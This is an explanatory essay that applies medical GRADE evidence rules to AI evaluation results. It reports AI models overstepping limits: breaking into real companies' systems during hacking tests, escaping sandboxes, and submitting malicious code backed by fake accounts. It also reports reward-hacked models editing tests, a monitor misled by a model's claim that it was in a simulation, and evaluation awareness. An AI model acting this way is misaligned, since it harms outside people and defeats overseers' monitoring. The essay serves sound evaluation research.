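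Two other models give some support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of them with rewards for passing tests, and those versions had learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The evidence is still narrow. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and smaller or mixed on the other two. All four stages came from a single run, so they are more like one patient examined four times than four independent patients. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that other training set-ups could give different results. The versions tested also hadn't gone through the safety training that released models receive.

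### Larger models, longer reasoning and incoherent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how the kind of error changes with scale. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is mostly bias. If it gives a different wrong answer each time, its error is mostly variance. They split errors with the formula

error = bias² + variance

and defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have low incoherence.

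In a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions. It rose on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy. Total error fell in both cases.

Incoherence can rise without a rise in harm. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, with 20 from bias and 20 from variance, and a larger one has an error of 10, with 3 from bias and 7 from variance. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, has risen from 50% to 70%, but the larger model has less error of both kinds. Even total error is only a stand-in for accidents, because most of the tests were exam questions and coding tasks.

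The study's clearest gradient is with the length of reasoning. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, their errors were more incoherent across all the tasks. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still much more incoherent.

But the researchers had not set the length of each attempt, just as no one had assigned the patients to take or skip their placebo. An attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers did set the dose, by giving models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all but one of the models. The length of an attempt is therefore a useful warning sign, but cutting reasoning short to make a model more consistent would be a mistake.

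### Which gradients are credible

| Dose | Outcome | As the dose rose | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Translators' speed and grades | Both improved | Yes, though compute's share is uncertain |
| Training compute | Consultants', analysts' and managers' speed | Perhaps improved | Not by itself |
| Training compute | Quality of their analytical work | No change | No gradient |
| Training compute, same post-training | Persuasion in a survey | Rose | Yes |
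| Training compute, released models | Persuasion in a survey | No clear change | No |
| Use of AI by novices | Success in the laboratory | No clear change | Unknown |
| Reinforcement learning | Siding with the grader | Rose | Yes, for one run |
| Model size | Incoherence on the hardest questions | Rose unevenly | Doubtful |
| Length of reasoning | Incoherence | Rose | As a warning sign, not as a cause |

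Persuasion is the best evidence that a harmful ability grows with compute, but the gradient is shallow. If compute grows fivefold a year, the slopes of 1.59 and 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute imply a gain of 1.1 to 1.3 points a year. By comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o were less than eight months apart and differed by 3.5 points.

Showing a credible gradient in biology would require at least three doses and far more people. Detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power requires about 320 people in each group. A trial comparing three generations of models with a control group would therefore need nearly 1,300 novices, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

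## Single dramatic demonstrations as large effects

A trial with nearly 1,300 novices would be slow and expensive. Many of the best-known results in AI come from a much quicker method, a single demonstration in which an AI system did something striking once, reported without a rate or a comparison group. The closest medical equivalent is a case report, which is almost always rated very low certainty under GRADE. Yet doctors were right to accept insulin for diabetes and ether for anaesthesia without randomised trials.

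### A bead in a child's nose

Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to work out how dramatic an effect has to be before doctors can do without a randomised trial. They suggest that the probability of getting such a difference by chance (P) should be below 0.01 and the rate ratio should be above 10. A rate ratio is like a relative risk, but compares how often something happens per unit of time.

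One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out. Suppose it had been stuck for two hours and the kiss took ten seconds. Two hours contain 720 periods of ten seconds, and the bead didn't come out in any of them. Zero removals would make the ratio infinite, so Glasziou and colleagues count half a removal instead:

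rate ratio = (1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440

If the kiss had no effect and the bead was equally likely to come out at any time, the chance that it would come out in those ten seconds was about 1 in 720, or 0.0014. One child is therefore enough to meet both conditions.

The rule needs a P-value as well as a ratio because a large ratio can still be a coincidence. If the bead had been stuck for only two minutes, the ratio would be 24, but the probability of a coincidence would be 1 in 12.

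The figure of 1,440 measures how quickly the bead came out, not how often the kiss works. In the only case series Glasziou and colleagues could find, the kiss worked for 15 of 19 children (79%, with an interval from roughly 57% to 91%). They warn that doctors are more likely to write up successes than failures, so a single report probably exaggerates the effect, as the first trials of a treatment tend to. They still thought 15 of 19 was enough to recommend the kiss without a trial.

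The calculation also assumes a stable background. A bead that hasn't moved for two hours will probably stay where it is for another ten seconds, but a migraine can lift at any moment. Glasziou and colleagues also consider port-wine stains, birthmarks that change little after childhood. If a stain has looked the same for ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment, the ratio is 80. But the chance of a coincidence, calculated as it was for the bead, is about 1 in 40, which fails the first condition. They call this case "relatively convincing" and suggest checking it by photographing the stain every three months and asking examiners who don't know the dates to pick out the picture taken after treatment.

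Their threshold of 10 is twice GRADE's cut-off for a very large effect. They point out that non-randomised evidence badly misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, but that the relative risks there were only about 2 or 0.5. They also admit that any threshold is a matter of judgment.

Guyatt and colleagues accept some of the same reasoning in Core GRADE. They say the case for rating up is stronger when patients respond rapidly, as with adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, or when the condition reliably gets worse without treatment.

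### Harms that occur only with the treatment

Guyatt and colleagues make a separate exception for some harms. Only people who have an operation can have complications from it, so the complication rate without the operation is zero, and researchers don't need an untreated group to measure it. A well-run study that follows only treated patients can therefore provide high-certainty evidence.

Their example is colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Researchers searched the records of more than 97,000 patients for hospital admissions within 30 days of the procedure. They found intestinal bleeding in 1.64 patients per 1,000 and a perforation (a hole in the bowel) in 0.85 per 1,000. Both are rare in any given month among people who haven't had a colonoscopy, so the procedure must have caused nearly all of these cases.

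In this study, a rate of 0.85 per 1,000 means that about 83 people had a perforated bowel. A report of only those 83 cases would have shown that colonoscopy can perforate the bowel, but not whether this happens to one patient in 1,000 or one in 20. To calculate the rate, the researchers needed a denominator, the number of people who had the procedure, but not a comparison group.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

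The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof on 5 September 2026, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

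An unsolved problem looks a lot like a lodged bead. It had gone about 26 years, or 228,000 hours, without a solution since the institute announced the prize, so

rate ratio = (1/88) / (0.5/228,000) ≈ 5,200

The chance of a coincidence, worked out as for the bead, is about 1 in 2,600. The result meets both conditions easily.

But this calculation treats an hour of work by 10,000 agents as equal to an hour in which perhaps a few dozen mathematicians were thinking about the problem. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, and the ratio of human hours to agent-hours depends on how long people had spent on the problem.

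| Hours people had spent on the problem | Rate ratio per hour of work |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.3 |
| 4.4 million | 10 |
| 20 million | 45 |

The ratio exceeds 10 only if people had spent more than 4.4 million hours on the problem, or about 85 mathematicians working on it full time for 26 years. That is possible for such a famous problem, but so is a much smaller total. The agents' total is also rough. OpenAI's figure is for agents running at the same time, and OpenAI moved more agents to the problem as the effort went on, so the winning group may have used fewer than 880,000 hours. Other groups also worked on the problem, and counting their hours would raise the total.

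Comparing effort in money gives yet another answer. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If it was $5 million, the ratio passes 10 once the human effort had cost more than $25 million, which would pay about ten mathematicians $100,000 a year for 26 years. The human effort seems quite likely to have cost that much, but this comparison leaves out the cost of training the model.

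The best unit depends on the question. Calendar time is probably more useful for predicting how soon other open problems might be solved. Hours of work are more relevant to whether an agent is a better mathematician than a person, and the ratio measured in hours could easily be below 10.

### The other problems and the human help

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* counts six Millennium problems as still open, and OpenAI's agents tried all of them along with several other problems. Then nearly 100 agents answered a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. The agents wrote roughly 300 billion tokens in total, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes.

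Calculating a ratio only for the problem that was solved introduces the same bias as doctors reporting only their successes. Correcting for this still leaves a large ratio. Suppose the agents had spent 88 hours on each of the six problems, or 528 problem-hours for one solution. People had been working on seven problems since 2000 and had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, after about three years. They had therefore spent roughly 160 problem-years for one solution, which gives a ratio of about 2,700. Unreported failures could lower it further, but it would take more than 500 of them, each as long as the successful effort, to bring the uncorrected ratio of 5,200 down to 10. That many unreported failures is hard to believe when each would have cost millions of dollars.

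The changing background is a bigger problem. Mathematicians build on each other's work, so a solution was probably much more likely in 2026 than in 2000. OpenAI also chose when to start, beginning on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumours turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the pair had actually solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force.

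This is a bit like treating a patient who has already started to recover. If people would have needed another year on average to solve Navier–Stokes, the ratio in calendar time is about 100 rather than 5,200. It falls below 10 only if they would have needed less than 37 more days.

The dispute over credit is about whether the agents had help from that pair's work. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the possibility that OpenAI's models had used the pair's data. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, and that its own proofs are significantly different. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use these companies'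 tools for unpublished discoveries.

For a rater, the dispute is about what counts as the treatment. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which included decades of published mathematics. OpenAI's staff picked the problems, gave different versions of the question to different groups, and used a coding tool to pass the best ideas between groups. If unpublished ideas also reached the agents, people deserve even more of the credit for the speed.

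The proof is sound whoever deserves the credit. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. We can therefore be certain that an AI system, with this much help, produced a valid proof of a major open problem. The rate ratio matters only for claims about how much faster AI is, or how much of that speed came from the AI rather than from the help it had.

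### Seven test runs, but out of how many?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September, and the four incidents took place in seven test runs.

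The colonoscopy exception seems to apply here. A test without an AI agent can't end with an AI agent breaking into a company, so the baseline is zero. But this only works if the outcome is defined narrowly. If the outcome were "a company suffers a break-in", the baseline would be well above zero, because human hackers often break into companies.

The denominator is harder to find.

| Runs counted | Runs with an incident | Rate |
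|---|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1.5 per 100 million |
| 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | 6 | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| 43 runs of a British government test, all with internet access | 9 | 21% |

The 481 million figure is too large a denominator because it comes from a wide search that Anthropic made to check whether it had missed anything, and it includes a great many tests unrelated to hacking. The 141,006 figure is closer, but it counts runs in which access was possible, and any with a sealed connection could not have produced an incident. The right denominator is the number of runs in which the connection was actually open. The rate would be 0.7% if there were 1,000 such runs and 14% if there were 50.

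Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figures in the last row. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The interval is wide, from roughly 11% to 35%, but nine in 43 is a proper rate for one model in one kind of test.

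The numerator needs care too. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach by July hadn't noticed anything themselves. The seven runs also aren't independent, since four were repeats of one exercise in which the model attacked the same company each time.

Comparing single incidents with each other can mislead. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped after realising that its target was real. It warned that this was not a controlled comparison, but still called the pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better and listed it among its reasons for "cautious optimism". Its researchers later re-ran that model many times from the point where it had stopped. It stopped again in only about 5.5% of the re-runs, so the original stop had mostly been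 luck.

### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2

A large effect has the same meaning as in GRADE when there are two groups, each with a denominator. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, a closed-off space for running programs, for the test. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

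The RR is 0.08, well below GRADE's cut-off of 0.2 for a very large effect. But we could just as well count the scenarios in which the model stayed inside, which would give a different RR.

| Outcome counted | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5 | RR | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used outside credentials or files | 3.1% | 39% | 0.08 | 25 |
| Did not | 96.9% | 61% | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Both rows describe the same results, yet the first would justify two extra levels and the second none. An RR for a common outcome can't be very large, because no rate can exceed 100%. If 61% of the runs with the old model stayed inside, the highest possible RR is 1.64, even if every run with the new model stayed inside.

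The same thing happens with test scores. A model that raises the success rate on some task from 90% to 99% has an RR of 1.1 for success and 0.1 for failure. A company advertising the model might prefer the second figure, and a rival the first, so raters should choose the outcome before they see which version looks better. GRADE's cut-offs make most sense for fairly rare outcomes, which here are the escapes. Giving the absolute difference also helps, since for the escapes it is 36 percentage points whichever way we count.

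The evidence from the two models may not need rating up. If Anthropic put both through the same scenarios, there is hardly any room for confounding, and the evidence can start at high certainty, like that from the scaling experiments, although the measurement could still be wrong.

### Why an E-value does not cover measurement errors

Even an E-value as high as 25 offers no protection against errors in recording the outcomes, because the formula treats the observed rates as correct.

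Suppose both models really went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the automated grader caught every case with Mythos 5 but only 8% of the cases with Mythos 5.2. The observed rates would be 39% and 3.1%, which give an E-value of 25 even though the true RR would be 1.

One of Anthropic's monitors was even more uneven than that grader when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged around 1% of the model's actions. When it could see only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of the same actions. In its reasoning, the model had described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor had let the actions pass on that basis. The difference is fifty-fold, with an E-value of 99.5.

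None of this is evidence that the 3.1% is wrong, since it came from a different test. Errors can also make an effect look smaller. If the grader had raised false alarms in 3% of scenarios with either model, the true rates would be about 0.1% and 37%, and the real effect would be larger than it looks. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2.

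A correct ratio may apply only to the test that produced it. After the incidents, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with its successor, Mythos 5.1, in three kinds of simulated task.

| Simulated task | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution: took a severely harmful action | 82% | 33% | 0.40 |
| Coding task that required leaving the sandbox: tried to leave | 59% | 0% | 0 |
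| Imitation of an attack by another company's models: carried it out | 0% | 0% | None |

In the hacking exercise, the newer model still did something severely harmful in a third of the runs, so someone who saw only the coding tasks would wrongly think the problem was solved. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably too high, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that they may not rank the models precisely.

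A different comparison in the imitation attack does show a striking effect. None of the eight released models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that its researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs (interval about 26% to 52%). Here the researchers measured the zero baseline instead of assuming it, and they knew what they had changed.

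### "Large effects" without an effect

Some reviewers have rated evidence up for a large effect when there was no effect to measure. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 systematic reviews of doctors' and researchers' worries about language models, such as invented references and leaks of patient data. It applies GRADE to each review, starting at low certainty, and includes a column for large effects.

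Their text credits eight reviews with large effects, while their table marks nine. Yet they explain that effect measures were "neither appropriate nor available" because the evidence was qualitative. Nobody had compared an exposed group with an unexposed one, so there was no RR to exceed 2.

The column seems to have affected the ratings. Nine of the 42 reviews ended at low certainty and the rest at very low, and eight of those nine had a mark for a large effect. Yarar and colleagues don't say how they decided which reviews to mark. They may have meant that the concerns were serious or that many people shared them. Both could well be true, but a widely shared worry isn't a large effect in GRADE's sense, because it is very weak evidence of how often the models do what people fear.

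The reviewers' ratings agreed fairly well, with an average score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Such agreement shows that people applied a rule in the same way, but not that the rule made sense for the material.

### What one case can prove

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises the use of anecdotes in research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. It argues that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits in what they studied and lacked a clear theory to test.

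The best-known of the ape stories is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language. On seeing a swan, Washoe signed "water" and then "bird". This could have been a new compound word, or one sign for the water and another for the bird. To decide, we would need to know how often Washoe put two signs together and how many of the pairs made no sense, which is again the missing denominator. Herbert Terrace's team went through film of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of the signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

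A single case can prove that something is possible, and for some purposes that is enough. One solution disproves the claim that no AI system could solve a Millennium problem. A safety argument that assumes a model will never attack a real company during a test fails after one attack, and whoever runs the tests should fix the environment without waiting to measure how often attacks happen.

The reply works only if we know what the case is an example of. A computer can check a proof, and the affected companies' records can confirm a break-in. Scheming is harder to confirm because it depends on why the system acted as it did. Washoe certainly made the two signs, but people disagreed about what they meant. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own incidents. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. The break-ins were still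 certain in September, but by then Anthropic thought the model's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted making such strong claims about beliefs based on what the model had said.

A striking case can also lead to an experiment. After Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, Anthropic's researchers re-ran the model from points in the original transcript. They changed one piece of evidence at a time and counted how often the model took any action against the company.

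| Change to the transcript | Acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The notice gives an RR of 0.33, with both denominators and a known treatment. The model's behavior evidently depended heavily on whether the model had permission and little on whether the company was real. Anyone who runs such exercises can apply this now by stating in the instructions which systems are off limits.

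## Biases that work against the finding

GRADE's third reason for rating up, worth one level, applies when every plausible remaining bias works against what the studies found. This happens when the studies found an effect that the biases should have shrunk, or found no effect although the biases should have created one.

A confounder that raises the risk makes an exposure look more harmful than it is when the confounder is more common among exposed people, as smoking was among coffee drinkers, and safer than it is when the confounder is less common among them.

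### Hospitals and condoms

Schünemann and colleagues describe a review of studies covering 38 million patients, which found higher death rates in private for-profit hospitals than in private not-for-profit ones. The not-for-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients. The for-profit hospitals probably had more patients with excellent insurance, and the income from that insurance could pay for resources that helped everyone treated there. Both biases would make for-profit hospitals look safer than they are, so a rater might raise the rating of the evidence from low to moderate.

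Such a bias can hide nearly all of an effect, as in this invented example. Suppose for-profit hospitals raise the risk of death from 20% to 30% for severely ill patients and from 2% to 3% for everyone else, which is an RR of 1.5 in both groups. If 10% of their patients are severely ill, compared with 20% in other hospitals, the overall death rate is 5.7% in for-profit hospitals and 5.6% in the others, so the observed RR is only 1.02.

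In five observational studies of men who have sex with men, the RR of HIV infection was 0.34 for those who used condoms (interval 0.21 to 0.54). The studies had not adjusted for the number of partners, and condom users were likely to have more. If that raised their underlying risk by half, the true RR would be about 0.23. Schünemann and colleagues rate this evidence up one level. Under Core GRADE, the size of the effect alone wouldn't be enough to rate it up, because the interval extends just above 0.5.

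But the rule requires *all* the plausible biases to work against the finding, and the condom example meets this requirement less clearly than the hospital one. Men who use condoms may be more careful in other ways, such as avoiding partners they know to be infected, which would make condoms look more protective than they are. A rater who finds this plausible shouldn't rate up just because the number of partners seems likely to matter more, since showing that would require estimating both biases.

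Opposing bias also supports only a one-sided claim. A rater can be more certain that the true RR is 0.34 or lower, but not that it is close to 0.34, because the number of partners may have distorted the result.

### Metformin and the MMR vaccine

The no-effect form is particularly useful for questions of safety, according to SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence*, a guide for readers of systematic reviews. Phenformin, a diabetes drug, causes lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors suspected that the related drug metformin did too, but very large observational studies found no association. Doctors who expected trouble would probably have over-reported lactic acidosis among people taking metformin. Schünemann and colleagues therefore think a rater could rate the evidence up one level.

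They give the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) as another example. The suspicion that it causes autism began with a 1998 report on 12 children, eight of whom had autism. The report has since been retracted, and *Vaccine Safety* explains that it made no true comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Symptoms of autism also tend to appear at about the age when children receive the vaccine, so some cases will appear soon after it by coincidence. After the scare, we would expect people to report autism more readily in vaccinated children, yet systematic reviews found no association.

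A null result can also come from a bias that hides a real effect. If doctors avoided giving metformin to patients prone to lactic acidosis, the people taking it would have started with a lower risk. Before rating up, a rater would need to know that the studies had accounted for this. The studies also have to be large, because knowing the direction of a bias doesn't narrow the confidence interval.

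### Primaquine and the Core GRADE version

*What is GRADE?*, an introduction by Reed Siemieniuk and Gordon Guyatt on the BMJ Best Practice website, lists bias that works against the finding as a reason for rating up, but in Core GRADE it is only a reason for not rating down. Guyatt and colleagues have raters check whether studies at high risk of bias dominate the evidence, for example by carrying more than 65% of the weight in the pooled result. If they do, raters normally lower the evidence by one level, unless the bias would have worked against the result.

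Their example is a meta-analysis of randomised trials that added the drug primaquine to an existing treatment to prevent the spread of malaria. The odds ratio for adverse events was 0.79, so patients who received primaquine seemed to have slightly fewer. The trials lacked blinding, which would normally be a reason to rate down the evidence. But doctors who know that a patient is taking an extra drug are more likely to blame it for any symptoms, so the lack of blinding should have made primaquine look worse, and the reviewers did not rate down.

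The published interval, 0.63 to 1.42, is lopsided. With a lower limit of 0.63, we would expect an upper limit of about 0.99, so one of the figures may be a misprint. If 1.42 is right, a moderate increase in adverse events could still have been missed by chance, and a rater would have to consider imprecision separately.

The handbook's version of the rule would allow moderate certainty for the hospital studies, while Core GRADE's would leave them at low unless the effect was large or had a credible gradient. Core GRADE's version is easier to apply to AI because the fault in the primaquine trials was a measurement problem rather than a confounder, and most of the known faults in AI tests are also measurement problems.

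### Which way AI tests err

| Fault in the test | Likely error | Conclusion it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Capability looks too low | The model can do the task |
| Scoring that rejects correct answers | Capability looks too low | The model can do the task |
| Training on the test questions | Capability looks too high | The model can't do the task |
| Monitor that misses cases | Bad behaviour looks too rare | The model misbehaves |
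| Scenario built to provoke | Bad behaviour looks too common | The model behaves well |
| Evaluation awareness | Bad behaviour looks too rare or too common | Depends on the model |

Elicitation means the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. In the persuasion experiments, choosing the best of several replies raised a small Llama model's effect by about half, so a test without that step would have missed about a third of the effect.

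Repeated attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Someone who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program, can then pick it out from the ten attempts.

Weak elicitation is a minor problem for the claim that a model can do at least as well as its score, but a serious one for the claim that a model can't do something dangerous. If the participants in the laboratory trial with 153 novices used the models poorly, the trial would have understated what a more skilful user could achieve, so this bias can't strengthen the evidence for its null result.

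### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, once the most prominent test of AI programming, had biases in both directions. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and it solves the problem if its revised code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, with three engineers checking each one.

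The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

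In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. The tests for one problem required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. The tests for one of these covered three faults, although the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, so the slowdown near 81% was poor evidence that models had stopped improving. However, the audit would have missed most tests that inflate scores by accepting wrong answers, because OpenAI didn't audit the problems that models had passed.

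OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. It had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem from the problem's ID alone.

These two faults can combine. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning contained information from the project's release notes about when that parameter was introduced. An unfair test is much easier to pass if the model remembers the answer, so the faulty tests gave contaminated models an extra advantage.

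Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. If it passed those 31 only from memory, its score without them would be 73.8%. If instead it solved those 31 legitimately, and the tests rejected correct solutions to the other 51, its score should have been 90.2%. Its leaderboard score of 80% could therefore be several points too high or too low. Memory may also have helped with the sound problems, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much.

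We shouldn't assume the two errors cancel, because the faulty tests were the same for every model but exposure to the answers could vary between models. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected this exposure and stopped reporting scores on it. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

Keeping the questions private would remove one bias and make the other easier to handle. If the only remaining fault is that some tests reject correct answers, the score is a lower limit on the model's ability, and a rater has no reason to rate down the claim that the model can do at least that well.

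### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about research AISI published in December 2026. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

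A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. cheema discusses a measure that comes closer to detecting such action. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for awareness of a test, then judged whether that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse.

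Suspecting a test can make a model more likely to behave badly if it concludes that its victims aren't real, although the usual worry is that suspicion makes it behave well. In the most severe case in AISI's July 2026 hacking exercise, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that everything was simulated therefore can't explain all of the attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and advise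 testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

Awareness can also confound comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. If newer models are more suspicious, and suspicion improves behaviour, training will look more effective than it is. This bias favours the finding, so it can't be a reason for rating up.

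As a rough calculation, suppose awareness always prevents bad behaviour when it shapes a choice, and that it never affected the older model. If it shapes choices in 43% of the newer model's runs, it could cut the rate of bad behaviour by 43%, much less than the 92% fall in sandbox violations between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If it shapes choices in 96% of runs, it could account for the whole fall. Neither the 43% nor the 96% comes from the sandbox test, so they can't settle the question. Measuring how often awareness shapes choices in that test would help.

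### Findings that could qualify

AISI's counts of cheating may be biased against the finding that models cheat. AISI repeatedly adjusted an automated monitor to reduce false alarms, and checked it against known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some, AISI treats the counts as lower limits. If false alarms are now rare, any missed cases would make cheating look less common than it is.

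The choice of tasks can instead inflate the count. In AISI's most striking case, a configuration error made a hacking exercise impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. An impossible task gives a model more reason to cheat, so counts that include such tasks may overstate how often it would cheat on ordinary ones. A count limited to solvable tasks would be easier to defend as a lower limit.

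OpenAI's evidence of contamination is another candidate for rating up, because a model may remember a problem without revealing it under questioning. The main bias in the other direction was that GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away. OpenAI used a second automated judge to check for this in the strongest cases. This check makes it quite certain that all three models had seen some of the problems, but the number remains uncertain.

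Missed cases work in favor of a null result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's wide search for further break-ins. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. But finding four out of four is compatible with a search that catches only about 40% of such incidents. Any missed incidents would make the result look cleaner, so GRADE's third reason for rating up doesn't apply.

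### A clean result under suspicion

A test in which a model never misbehaves resembles the metformin studies, where researchers looked for harm and found none. Its evidence could be rated up for the same reason only if every plausible bias would have made bad behaviour look more common. A scenario built to provoke bad behaviour does have that effect, but a model may behave better than usual if the scenario looks like a test. A more extreme scenario may provoke more bad behaviour but also look more artificial, so it can bias the result in both directions.

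Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 runs. If those runs resemble ordinary use, its true rate of bad behaviour is probably below 0.3%. But if the model considered in 96% of the runs that it might be in a test, only 40 remain in which it apparently didn't. With no bad behaviour in 40 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Even those 40 may be unreliable, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

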